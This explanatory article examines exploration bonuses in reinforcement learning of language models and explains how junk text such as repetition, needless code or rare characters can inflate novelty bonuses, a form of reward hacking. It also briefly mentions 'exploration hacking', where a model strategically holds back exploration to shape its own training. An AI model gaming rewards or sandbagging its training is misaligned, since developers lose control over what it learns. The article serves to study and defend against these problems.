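# Exploration bonuses in language-model reinforcement learning: how junk text earns them and how filters try to stop it

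## What is an exploration bonus, and why give one to a language model?

An exploration bonus, also called an intrinsic reward, is an extra reward that developers give a learning system for trying things it has seldom tried. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Researchers have applied the idea to language models that learn to solve mathematics problems or write database queries. They give the bonus for text that scores as novel or uncertain, in some versions even when the final answer is wrong.

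Some exploration bonuses start from a score for every word or word fragment. Text that does nothing to solve the problem, such as repetition, needless code or rare characters, can score well. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) named these exploits and proposed three filters against them as part of a training method called MERCI. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

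### Training on problems with checkable answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers call the model the policy when they treat it as a rule for choosing tokens. A response, also called a trajectory or rollout, is a complete text that the model writes for one prompt.

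In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers train a model on problems whose answers a program can check. In mathematics the checker compares final answers, and for code it can run tests. The model writes several responses to the same problem, say eight, and the checker gives each an outcome reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that the model makes several attempts because the training rule needs both successful and failed ones, so that it can favour the successful ones.

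The usual rule for making that comparison is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its use in training a well-known reasoning model. GRPO converts the reward R of each response into an advantage A, which measures how much better that response did than the others in its group:

A = (R − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so GRPO already gives a larger advantage to a success that is rare within its group. In their mathematics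 experiments, Zhang and colleagues scored wrong answers −1 instead of 0, which changes the mean and standard deviation but not the advantages.

GRPO then assigns each response's advantage to every token in it. The update raises the probability of each token in the two correct responses and lowers it for each token in the six wrong ones, within limits that keep any single update small. This is crude, because it also makes pointless remarks in correct solutions more likely and good ideas in failed solutions less likely.

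### Why developers want more exploration

An outcome reward is sparse because it arrives only once, at the end of a response. In Zhang and colleagues' mathematics runs, a response of up to 3,072 tokens received a single reward. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also note in their survey of the field, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning. If each step has a 90% chance of being correct, a 20-step solution succeeds about 12% of the time and a 50-step solution about 0.5%.

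When all eight attempts at a hard problem fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The same happens when all eight attempts at an easy problem succeed. Bay and Yearick calculated that, at eight attempts per problem, 44% of the problems in Big-Math would give no signal. Big-Math is a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B.

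The model can solve some of those problems, but training seldom samples a correct answer. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, considers a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries. A group of eight responses contains no correct answer 92.3% of the time, while a sample of 256 has about a 92% chance of containing at least one.

Mean@k is the average accuracy over k attempts, while pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Training can raise one measure while lowering the other. For example, a model that solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time has an average accuracy of 26%, and in 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first success rate to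 90% and lowers the second to zero, average accuracy rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

Zhang and colleagues observed a mild version of this in GRPO without a bonus. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, on 512 problems per step with eight responses to each. They stopped their main comparison at step 120 because they had seen pass@k drop sharply in longer training, but they continued one GRPO run to step 260 to document the drop.

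| Benchmark | k | pass@k, untrained | pass@k, step 120 | pass@k, step 260 | mean@k, step 120 | mean@k, step 260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 46.7 | 11.2 | 12.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 28.7 | 28.3 |
| Minerva | 16 | 50.4 | 64.0 | 59.6 | 41.8 | 42.8 |
| MATH500 | 16 | 88.6 | 91.8 | 88.8 | 79.0 | 78.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 16 | 56.7 | 59.7 | 56.4 | 40.3 | 40.8 |
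| College Math | 8 | 44.2 | 49.2 | 48.1 | 42.0 | 42.7 |
| Average as printed | | 60.5 | 65.8 | 61.6 | 40.5 | 41.0 |

Between steps 120 and 260, average mean@k rose slightly, from 40.5 to 41.0, while average pass@k fell from 65.8 to 61.6, most of the way back to the untrained model's 60.5. (The six pass@k figures for step 120 average 65.2, so the paper's 65.8 is probably a slip and the fall slightly smaller.) This is one run, and the two AIME benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Still, pass@k fell on all six benchmarks. On AIME 2024, the model at step 260 got 28.3% of its attempts right, against 10.7% for the untrained model. Training had made the model much more reliable on problems it could solve, but the set of problems it could solve at all had shrunk since step 120.

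Other groups have found the same pattern. *DeepSeekMath* reported early on that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many responses but left pass@k unchanged. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model for 20 passes over a different set of problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

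They attribute the narrowing to a feedback loop. The model samples its most likely correct solutions most often, so those are reinforced most and become even more likely, at the expense of other correct solutions. Late in training, most of the effort also goes to problems from which the model has little left to learn, as the share on which at least seven of eight attempts succeeded rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Zhou also attributes the losses on hard problems to updates from easier ones. A group of eight failures does not itself push the model towards wrong answers, but all problems share the same parameters, so those updates can erase a rare correct approach before the model samples it. This explanation is based on an idealized case with one correct and one incorrect way of answering.

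It is debatable how much the fall in pass@k shows about a model's ability. Yuan and colleagues followed problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that ordinary training made a fair number of them solvable. But the model also stopped being able to solve a larger number of other problems, which hid the gains in the total. On this reading, training does find new solutions but has trouble keeping the old ones. Either way, a developer has reason to want a model that keeps trying different approaches.

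### Paying for novelty

Random sampling already supplies some variety. Developers can increase it by raising the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens come up more often, or by using entropy regularization, which adds a term to the training objective that favours spread-out probabilities. Both methods work one token at a time, but Yang and colleagues point out that a model can produce many differently worded texts that all follow the same plan. Zhang and colleagues compare the situation to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game notorious among researchers because it awards points only after a long and exact sequence of moves, which random button-pressing almost never produces.

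Researchers devised bonuses for such games that reward the player for reaching situations it has rarely visited, and that shrink with repeated visits. The bonus supplies a signal where the game gives none. Bonuses for language models reward unfamiliar text, and methods differ in what they count as unfamiliar. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses, among other signals, how improbable a response is under the model that wrote it. MERCI estimates how often the model has been in a similar situation before.

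With its filters in place, MERCI made encouraging but modest gains over plain GRPO. At step 120, its average pass@k was 67.4, against 65.8 for GRPO, and its average mean@k was 42.2, against 40.5. Mean@k improved on every benchmark. The gain in pass@k came almost entirely from the two AIME sets, where MERCI solved four more of the sixty problems, while small changes on the other four benchmarks nearly cancelled out.

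Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) note a drawback of bonuses in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*. A bonus gives the model a second objective, which developers must carefully balance against the first. The researchers prefer to train directly for pass@k, so that the reward itself favours a group of attempts in which at least one succeeds.

### Dense and per-response bonuses

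A bonus can be per-response, with one number for the whole text, or dense, with a separate value at every token. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a per-response bonus, computing a novelty score for each response and adding it to the main reward with a weight of 0.1. *ExTra* (2026) also scores whole responses, but it compares each one with earlier responses and rewards novelty only if the answer is correct.

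Whether a bonus is per-response or dense matters once it is added to the advantage. In the earlier group of eight, each wrong response had an advantage of −0.58. If one of them earns a per-response bonus of 0.2, all its tokens have an advantage of −0.38, and the update still discourages the response, but less strongly. If the bonus is dense instead, and one odd token in the response earns 0.8 while the rest earn nothing, that token has an advantage of +0.22. The update then makes the token more likely, even though the response is wrong.

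MERCI has features of both. It computes a dense bonus, filters it token by token, and then combines what remains into one number per response, which it adds to the advantage. Yang and colleagues therefore list it among the methods that work on whole responses. However, the filters act on the token scores, and any junk that earns a high score at particular positions would affect those scores too. When Zhang and colleagues tried adding the token scores directly to the token advantages, average pass@k was 63.2 and average mean@k was 39.3, both below plain GRPO with no bonus.

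### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A standard example, which Yang and colleagues retell, is a boat-racing game in which a program earned points for picking up items as well as for winning. The program learned to circle a small area, collecting the same items over and over, and never finished the race.

An outcome reward for a correct final answer gives the policy fairly little to exploit, since the checker tests only that answer. Yang and colleagues argue that every component a developer adds to the reward gives the policy something more to exploit. With an exploration bonus, the developer wants different ways of solving the problem, but the software measures the novelty of the text, and a string of rare characters may be very novel. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, use the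 term "exploration hacking" for a different problem, in which a model strategically alters its own exploration, for instance by holding back, to influence what training does to it.

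## How is the novelty of a token measured?

The simplest measure of novelty is a count. In small problems, a program can record how often it has reached each situation, or state, and add a bonus of 1/√n to its reward on the nth visit. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The formula uses a square root because the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The bonus is therefore roughly proportional to the uncertainty in the program's estimate of the state's value.

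For a language model, the state is the prompt plus all the text written so far, so a token's novelty depends on its context. The same word can score high in one place and low in another. Exact counts are useless because the model will almost never write the same text twice once a response is a few dozen tokens long. Nearly every count would be 1, and nearly every token would earn the full bonus. Researchers instead have to let similar texts share a count, called a pseudo-count, or find some other sign that a text is unfamiliar.

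### Hashed counts

Dai and colleagues first tried to sort responses into cells and count the visits to each cell. At each token, a layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state. They reduced a response's hidden states to a single vector, for instance by averaging them, then multiplied this vector by a random matrix and kept only the signs of the results. The signs form a k-bit code, and responses with the same code belong to the same cell. A response in a cell with n visits would earn a bonus proportional to 1/√n.

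The method did not work, because most responses fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones. Each bit of the code is the sign of a random projection, and two vectors at an angle θ get the same sign with probability 1 − θ/π. Vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99 therefore agree on each bit about 95.5% of the time. With a 16-bit code, they share a cell 48% of the time and differ by a single bit another 36% of the time. Dai and colleagues concluded that a fixed vector describes a long chain of reasoning too poorly to tell different approaches apart.

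This experiment was preliminary, and it is evidence against using cells more than against using hidden representations in general. *ExTra* measures novelty as the cosine distance between sentence embeddings, which are also fixed vectors. This distance can still rank nearby responses that a cell would treat as identical.

### The coin flipping network

*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) presents a method for estimating counts without storing them. Each time a state comes up, even if it has come up before, the software makes d new flips of a fair coin and records the results as a vector of +1s and −1s. A neural network then learns to predict the vector from the state by minimizing the squared error.

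The coin flips can't be predicted from the state, so the network's best output is the average of all the vectors that have accompanied that state. After one visit, the average is the vector itself, so every output is +1 or −1. After many visits, the pluses and minuses mostly cancel and the outputs are close to zero. The size of the outputs can therefore be used to estimate how often the state has come up.

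The relation is exact on average. Let c₁, …, cₙ be the results of one coin over n visits, and let z be their mean. Then

z² = (1/n²) × (the sum of cᵢcⱼ over all pairs i, j)

The n terms with i = j each equal 1. Every other term multiplies two independent flips, so its expected value is zero. The expected value of z² is therefore n/n² = 1/n. Averaging over all d coins makes the estimate less noisy, and if f(s) is the network's output for state s, then

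(1/d) ‖f(s)‖² ≈ 1/n

With four visits, for example, the four flips add up to ±4 with probability 2/16, to ±2 with probability 8/16 and to 0 with probability 6/16. The corresponding values of z² are 1, 1/4 and 0, so its expected value is 2/16 × 1 + 8/16 × 1/4 = 1/4.

| Visits, n | Typical size of one output | Mean squared output, 1/n | Standard deviation of that estimate with 20 coins | Bonus, 1/√n |
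|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.1 |

With 20 coins, the estimate of 1/n is typically off by about 30% once a state has had more than a few visits. That is accurate enough to distinguish a state with four visits from one with a hundred, but not from one with five.

Earlier pseudo-counts relied on a model that assigns a probability to every state, and they worked only if the model met strict conditions. For example, developers had to update it exactly once per visit, which ruled out training in batches. The coin flipping network has no such restrictions. Lobel and colleagues used it to recover counts accurately in two simple simulated worlds where the true counts were known, while other pseudo-count methods did not. There is no equivalent test for long texts, because their true counts are nearly all 1.

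The method is usable for text because the network generalizes. Lobel and colleagues showed that a linear network counts directions in the space of representations rather than individual states. Two texts therefore share a count to the extent that their representations overlap. Whether this helps depends on what the representations capture. Ideally, two wordings of the same argument would share a count, but a new argument would not share one with older arguments that use similar words.

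There is some evidence that hidden states can be used to measure novelty in reasoning rather than wording. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, used a coin flipping network in tree search, where a program extends several partial solutions and decides which to pursue. In one of their examples, two branches reached the same quadratic equation by the same substitution, in different words, and a third used a different identity. The search had visited the first branch eight times and the other two once each, so exact counts made the second and third look equally new. The network's learned pseudo-counts were similar for the first two branches and different for the third. Replacing exact counts with pseudo-counts at test time raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.79 points for one model and 2.71 for another. This improvement is only indirect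 evidence that the pseudo-counts follow the reasoning, but it would be hard to explain if they were mostly noise.

A state unlike anything in the training data should get the largest bonus, but Lobel and colleagues found that an ordinary network tends to output values near zero for such a state, just as it does for a very familiar one. They solved this by adding the output of a second network with frozen random weights, scaled so that a new state starts with a pseudo-count of about 1. Training gradually cancels this addition for states that recur.

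### How MERCI uses it

Researchers had applied coin flipping networks to language models before MERCI. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) describes one that counts whole prompt-response pairs. Zhang and colleagues apply the method at every token.

The method uses two copies of the language model, started from the same checkpoint. One copy is the policy. The other is used only to estimate novelty and has a small added network, or head, on its final hidden layer. At each training step, the policy generates responses and the second copy processes them. The head turns the hidden state at every token into 20 numbers, one per coin, and the mean of their squares is that token's score. The software then draws new coin flips and updates the head so that similar text scores a little lower next time.

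An untrained head would give arbitrary scores, so Zhang and colleagues train the coin flipping network on the original model's responses to the training problems before reinforcement learning starts. They say this keeps the early scores from misleading the policy. Their description of MERCI doesn't mention a frozen random network like the one Lobel and colleagues added, so the score of a very strange string depends on how the head happens to generalize.

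Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for how they combine the token scores. Adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text, so the next state is certain and only the reward is uncertain. They treat 1/n as the variance of the reward estimate. Variances add up along a response, so the square root should be taken after summing them. If 100 tokens each have a variance of 1, this gives √100 = 10, whereas taking the roots first gives 100, which greatly overstates the uncertainty of long responses. In practice, MERCI also divides the sum by the length of the response before taking the root. This departs from the theory, but it prevents a response from getting a larger bonus merely for being long.

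### Surprisal under the current policy

A trained language model already supplies one measure of unfamiliarity, the probability of each token. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.69, one with 1% has 4.6 and one with 0.1% has 6.9. Dai and colleagues average this over the T tokens of a response o to a prompt q:

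B_actor(q, o) = −(1/T) × (the sum of log π(oₜ | o₍<t₎, q) over all tokens t)

Here π is the current policy, also called the actor, and o₍<t₎ is the part of the response before token t. The exponential of B_actor is the perplexity of the response.

The bonus is meant to correct overconfidence. Dai and colleagues proved that, in an idealized training step, the bonus helps the most surprising correct responses most and leaves the largest penalty on the wrong responses the model was most sure of. CDE also caps the bonus and withdraws it later in training.

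A count-based bonus shrinks with every visit, whatever the outcome, but surprisal shrinks only when the policy makes the text more likely. If a phrase keeps turning up in wrong answers, training lowers its probability, which raises its surprisal and makes it look newer. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) avoids this by measuring surprisal under a frozen reference model.

Yang and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that surprisal mixes up unusual wording with real exploration.

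### Disagreement among value estimators

CDE's second bonus requires a critic, a model that reads a partial response and estimates the reward it will eventually get. GRPO does without one, but the older method Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a critic alongside the policy. Dai and colleagues gave the critic K output heads on a shared language model, and each head makes its own estimate. The bonus at a token is the standard deviation of these estimates:

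B_critic = std(V₁, …, V_K)

Suppose four heads estimate the reward of a partial solution at 0.20, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30. The standard deviation of these estimates is about 0.035. If the estimates are instead 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, it is about 0.29, and the token's bonus is roughly eight times as large. The estimates should be close together where the heads were trained on plenty of similar text and spread out where they were trained on little. The bonus is dense because CDE adds it to the advantage separately at each token.

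Consistent with that idea, the average disagreement fell steadily during training and was lower on the training problems than on AMC23, a set of competition problems, or GPQA, a set of science questions outside mathematics. Dai and colleagues also proved that the disagreement converges to a constant times a standard count-based bonus in a simplified linear setting.

The constant in the proof is proportional to √((1 − ζ)/ζ), where ζ is the fraction of the data that each head trains on. If every head trains on all the data, ζ is 1 and the constant is zero, so there should be no disagreement. Yet with four heads, Dai and colleagues got almost the same average accuracy at ζ = 1 (48.5%) as at ζ = 0.5 (48.4%). Some of the disagreement in practice must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the heads' different starting weights, and the theorem does not show that this part behaves like a count.

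### Prediction error against a fixed random network

Random network distillation, another method from video-game research, uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, so it computes an arbitrary but consistent function of its input. Researchers train the other network, the predictor, to reproduce the target's output on every text that comes up. The predictor becomes accurate on the kinds of text it has practised on and remains inaccurate elsewhere. The bonus is its error:

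bonus(s) = ‖f_predictor(s) − f_target(s)‖² / (the standard deviation of such errors so far)

*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, IMAGINE (earlier called i-MENTOR), on this idea. IMAGINE's two networks are tiny, with layers of 16, 8 and 1 units, and are separate from the language model.

IMAGINE reports that scoring every token this way takes a lot of computation and makes long texts look novel simply because they are long. Each partial response is a separate input, so five responses of 253, 416, 515, 549 and 701 tokens produce 2,434 inputs. All five responses supply a beginning of 200 tokens, but only one supplies a beginning of 600, so the predictor gets far more practice on short texts. IMAGINE therefore scores only complete responses.

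In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) apply the same method to the language model's own hidden states, averaged over the response. They compute these states without the prompt, so the score reflects only the response's novelty. In preliminary experiments, several middle layers gave a cleaner signal than the last layer. This finding may not carry over to MERCI, which uses only the last layer but has a different estimator.

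The weakness of random network distillation is that nobody knows how fast the error should fall. The coin-flip method is designed to give a bonus of 0.5 after four visits, whereas the error in random network distillation depends on the networks, the learning rate and how hard the target is to imitate. Lobel and colleagues also found that when they made the outcomes of moves in two games more random, random network distillation's performance dropped faster than their own method's.

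### Entropy of the next-token distribution

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are at a given position:

H = −(the sum of π(v) log π(v) over every token v in the vocabulary)

Entropy is the average surprisal of the tokens the model might draw at a given position. Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 90% and two others 5% each. The entropy is 0.39 whichever token the software draws, because it describes the position as a whole. The surprisal depends on the token drawn, and is 0.11 for the likely token and 3.0 for either of the others.

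Dai and colleagues criticize entropy as a measure because an entropy bonus treats a confident mistake and an unlikely correct choice at the same position alike. But entropy marks places where the solution could branch. Yang and colleagues report that tokens involved in planning and transitions have higher entropy than those that carry out a calculation. In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) add an entropy-based term to the advantage with one extra line of code. They intend it to encourage longer and deeper reasoning, not uncertainty for its own sake.

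### Computing cost

Surprisal takes almost no extra computation, since the training software already computes the probability of every token the model writes. Entropy needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at each position, though Yang and colleagues mention a method that saves computation by using only part of the vocabulary. The extra heads in CDE share one large model and add little computation to a method that already has a critic, but with GRPO a developer would have to add the critic too. Dai and colleagues give no timings for either bonus.

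MERCI keeps a second copy of the language model in memory and runs every response through it. Zhang and colleagues call the additional computation minimal and say the second network can train in parallel with the policy, but they give no timings. The tree-search version needs no second copy. It attaches a linear head to the policy's own hidden states and blocks the head's training signal from changing the policy. For this version, Zhang and colleagues report almost no computational overhead compared with ordinary tree search.

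Only Gao and colleagues published training times. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on two versions of Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target.

| Task | GRPO, hours | With IMAGINE | Increase | PPO, hours | With IMAGINE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.88 | 2% | 0.70 | 0.73 | 4% |
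| Countdown, 3 or 4 numbers | 12.13 | 14.55 | 20% | 7.43 | 7.81 | 5% |
| Countdown, 4 numbers | 11.69 | 13.03 | 11% | 6.97 | 7.20 | 3% |

The IMAGINE paper describes the additional time as negligible, which understates an increase of 20%. IMAGINE also made responses longer, which probably added more time than the tiny networks did.

Yang and colleagues note that nobody has tested these estimators against each other on a shared benchmark, so the compute they require is one of the few ways to compare them.

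### What scores highly before reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues examined their coin flipping network after pretraining, before the policy had received any bonus. They coloured the tokens in individual responses by score. They also took the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in each response, kept the runs of adjacent tokens and counted which runs occurred most often.

Unusual reasoning steps, specialist mathematical terms, and Python code with its output stood out. A developer would hope for unusual reasoning steps. The specialist terms are ambiguous, since a rare term can introduce a new method or be added to an old one without changing it. The code was useless because the model had no tool for running programs in these mathematics tasks and wrote the supposed output itself. Zhang and colleagues class such code as noise.

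The check is limited because Zhang and colleagues trained and examined the network on the same responses, and judged for themselves that the high-scoring steps were novel reasoning. They also removed code before compiling the frequencies, so the results do not show how much of the top 30% was code. But the high scores for code cannot come from exploitation, because the policy had not yet had a chance to pursue the bonus. The network scored code highly because it was uncommon in the original model's responses.

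## Why can junk text earn the bonus?

An exploration bonus rewards novel text whether or not it helps. Junk can spread only after the model writes some by chance, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model samples. If the junk raises a response's bonus above those of other responses to the same problem, the update makes all of that response's tokens more likely, including the junk. The next batch then contains more junk, and the cycle repeats.

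The outcome reward discourages junk text only when the junk spoils the final answer. A checker that grades only the final answer gives full marks to a correct solution with a pointless block of code in the middle, as long as the response fits within the length limit.

Whether junk text raises the bonus depends on how the software combines the token scores and on what kinds of text the estimator scores as new. The effect of the combining method follows arithmetically from the published formulas, but the effects of the estimators are harder to predict, and much of the reasoning about them has not been tested directly.

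### Length

The simplest way to combine token scores is to add them up, which pays for length whatever the text contains. Suppose every token has a variance of 1 and a response grows from 100 tokens to 200:

| How the scores are combined | 100 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of per-token bonuses | 100 | 200 |
| Square root of the summed variances | 10 | 14.1 |
| Square root of the average variance | 1 | 1 |

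Adding a hundred tokens of filler doubles the bonus under the first rule, raises it by 41% under the second, and leaves it unchanged under the third.

MERCI's argument for summing variances before taking the root comes from O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*. An ordinary Bellman equation, a basic tool of reinforcement learning, sets the value of a situation equal to the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. The uncertainty Bellman equation does the same for the variance of the estimates. In the form that Zhang and colleagues use for text, it is an inequality:

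U(s, a) ≤ Var[r(s)] + (the sum of π(a′ | s′) U(s′, a′) over all next tokens a′)

Here s is the text so far, a is the token added to it and s′ is the resulting text. Var[r(s)] is the variance of the reward estimate at s, and U is the variance of the estimated total reward from s on. The general equation has another term for uncertainty about where an action leads, but Zhang and colleagues drop it because adding a given token to a text always gives the same result. The formula adds up the variances from the end of a response back to its beginning, and the square root is taken after that.

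O'Donoghue and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice between two actions. One leads to a single reward with variance σ². The other leads to a chain of H rewards with variance σ²/H each, so the two totals are equally uncertain. After n tries of each action, the standard deviation of either estimate is σ/√n. But a program that adds a bonus at every step gives the chain

H × σ/√(Hn) = σ√(H/n)

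The bonus for a chain of H steps is √H times too large. With ten steps, it is 3.2 times too large, and the program would have to try the chain ten times as often before the two bonuses were equal. O'Donoghue and colleagues simulated this case with a single reward worth 1 on average and a chain worth nothing. The program with per-step bonuses took much longer to settle on the better action than one that used the uncertainty equation. Filler in a response resembles the worthless chain because it adds steps without adding value.

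The theory fits text only loosely because the proof in the MERCI paper assumes that errors in the reward estimates for different tokens are independent. Errors at neighbouring tokens are probably correlated, since a network whose estimates are inaccurate for one line of a code block is likely to be inaccurate on the next. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the standard deviations would add, and the correct figure for 100 tokens would be 100 instead of 10.

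The meaning of the variance at each token is also unclear, because the only reward usually comes at the end, so there is nothing to estimate at the other tokens. When novelty stands in for this variance, a token can earn a bonus even if it has no reward of its own and doesn't affect the final one.

MERCI's final formula also divides by length:

B = √((1/l) × the sum of vᵢ over the retained tokens i)

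Here vᵢ is the score of token i, l is the length of the response, and the retained tokens are those that pass the filters. If every token passes, B is the square root of the average score. The division by l can be reconciled with O'Donoghue and colleagues' example, in which each of the H steps carries 1/H of a fixed total. A mathematics problem with one reward for the final answer is similar, since the reward available doesn't grow with the length of the solution.

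Length can still affect the bonus through the scores, because the network is trained on fewer long beginnings than short ones. Gao and colleagues illustrated this with five responses, from 253 to 701 tokens long. If each token's score were 1/n, where n is the number of responses that reach its position, every token in the shortest response would score 1/5, for a bonus of 0.447. In the longest response, the final 152 tokens would score 1 each, raising the average to 0.418 and the bonus to 0.647. This is an extreme case, because a real network's scores also depend on the words, but the tendency should be the same.

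### Junk that scores above the average

Averaging removes the reward for dull padding, but any token that scores above the response's current average still raises the bonus. Take a solution of 100 tokens that score 0.2 on average, and assume there are no filters:

| Response | Tokens | Average score | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution alone | 100 | 0.200 | 0.447 |
| With 20 junk tokens at 1.0 | 120 | 0.333 | 0.577 |
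| With 20 filler tokens at 0.05 | 120 | 0.175 | 0.418 |
| Without its 50 most routine tokens | 50 | 0.300 | 0.548 |

Adding the 20 junk tokens raises the bonus by 29%. The last row assumes that half the tokens in the original solution score 0.1 and half score 0.3. Cutting the routine tokens, which score 0.1, also raises the bonus, although the model may then get the answer wrong. If the bonus were the only reward, the highest-scoring response would be all junk.

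MERCI next standardizes the bonuses within each group of responses to the same problem, as GRPO does with rewards. Suppose seven of eight responses have a bonus of 0.447 and the eighth has 0.577 because of its junk. The eighth gets a standardized bonus of +2.65, and it would get the same if the junk had raised its bonus only to 0.45, because standardizing divides by the spread within the group. Real responses differ in many other ways, and those differences would usually outweigh an advantage that small. MERCI also scales the standardized bonus down and caps it. Even so, junk can raise a response's standardized bonus without being very novel, as long as it is more novel than what the other responses contain.

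### Whether the novelty runs out

A count-based bonus should correct itself, because as the policy writes more code, the coin flipping network trains on more of it and should give it a lower bonus.

Standardizing weakens this correction. If every score in a group falls to a hundredth of its former value, the bonuses fall to a tenth, but so do their mean and spread, so the standardized bonuses do not change. Junk therefore keeps earning the bonus after it becomes familiar, until it is no more novel than the other responses to the same problem.

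Junk text can also stay new because it has so many possible forms. A set of 1,000 rare characters allows 10³⁰ different ten-character strings. MERCI's main GRPO run on mathematics produced 4,096 responses per step, or about 490,000 over 120 steps. A program that kept exact counts would therefore treat practically every such string as new throughout training.

A learned pseudo-count might not keep rewarding gibberish, because it counts features of the hidden state, and there are far fewer of those than there are strings. A modest number of examples could make all gibberish familiar if the language model represents it in much the same way, but the novelty would last much longer if the hidden state preserves the characters and their order. Lobel and colleagues found that their network gave outputs near zero for very unfamiliar inputs until they corrected for it, so rare characters might even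 earn little from the start.

Zhang and colleagues list rare characters among the content a model might generate "solely to chase the bonus". But the high-scoring text they describe consists of reasoning steps, technical terms and code, so it is unclear whether rare characters score well.

### Which junk suits which estimator

Junk text that earns a large bonus from one estimator may earn nothing from another. The entries below are predictions based on how each estimator works, except for the high initial scores for code under MERCI's pseudo-count.

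| Estimator | Repetition | Needless code | Rare characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count of the text so far | High, since each extension is new | High, for the same reason | High, for the same reason |
| Learned pseudo-count | Depends on how much the hidden state changes between copies | High at first, then falling | Depends on how the network generalizes |
| Surprisal under the current policy | Low after the first copy or two | High while the policy seldom writes code | High while the choice of characters stays random |
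| Disagreement among value estimators | Low once similar text is common in training | High while the estimators disagree about its effect on the reward | High at first, then falling |
| Error against a fixed random network | High if the response as a whole is unusual | High until code is common in training | High while new strings differ enough from earlier ones |

A surprisal bonus discourages repetition because once a phrase has appeared two or three times in a row, a language model usually assigns a high probability to another repetition. If each repeated token has a probability of 99%, its surprisal is only 0.01. Adding 100 such tokens to a 100-token solution with an average surprisal of 0.5 lowers the average to about 0.26. Incoherent text raises the average, and Yang and colleagues warn that a model can use it to inflate its novelty score. Dai and colleagues note that their own bonus,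 if unconstrained, might encourage improbable responses of low quality.

With exact counting, the tenth copy of a sentence qualifies as new because no earlier text consisted of the same solution followed by ten copies. But nearly every other long text also qualifies, so repetition earns no more than ordinary writing unless the software adds up the scores.

Sources seem to disagree about whether MERCI's learned count discourages repetition. Yang and colleagues write that the method directly penalizes it, while Zhang and colleagues list meaningless repetition among the ways to chase the bonus. They may mean different kinds of repetition. A policy that solves every problem by the same method revisits similar hidden states from one response to the next, so their counts rise and the bonus shrinks, as intended. When a sentence repeats within one response, its copies may also have similar hidden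 states, which would lower the bonus as the network trains on them. But each state also reflects all the text before it, and ten identical sentences in a row are rare in the training data, so the repetition might look novel.

MERCI replaces negative standardized bonuses with zero, so a repetitive response can miss out on a bonus, but its original advantage is never reduced.

### The noisy television

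Researchers knew that curiosity can reward useless novelty long before anyone applied it to language models. In early work, a program earned a reward whenever its predictions were wrong. Normally the predictions improve, the rewards stop and the program explores something else. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, pointed out that this fails where events are random, because the predictions stay wrong and the program keeps earning rewards without learning anything.

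Schmidhuber's solution was to reward improvement in the predictions rather than prediction error. In a simulated world with 100 states, where some reactions were random, a program with this reward learned the predictable reactions up to ten times faster than one that explored at random.

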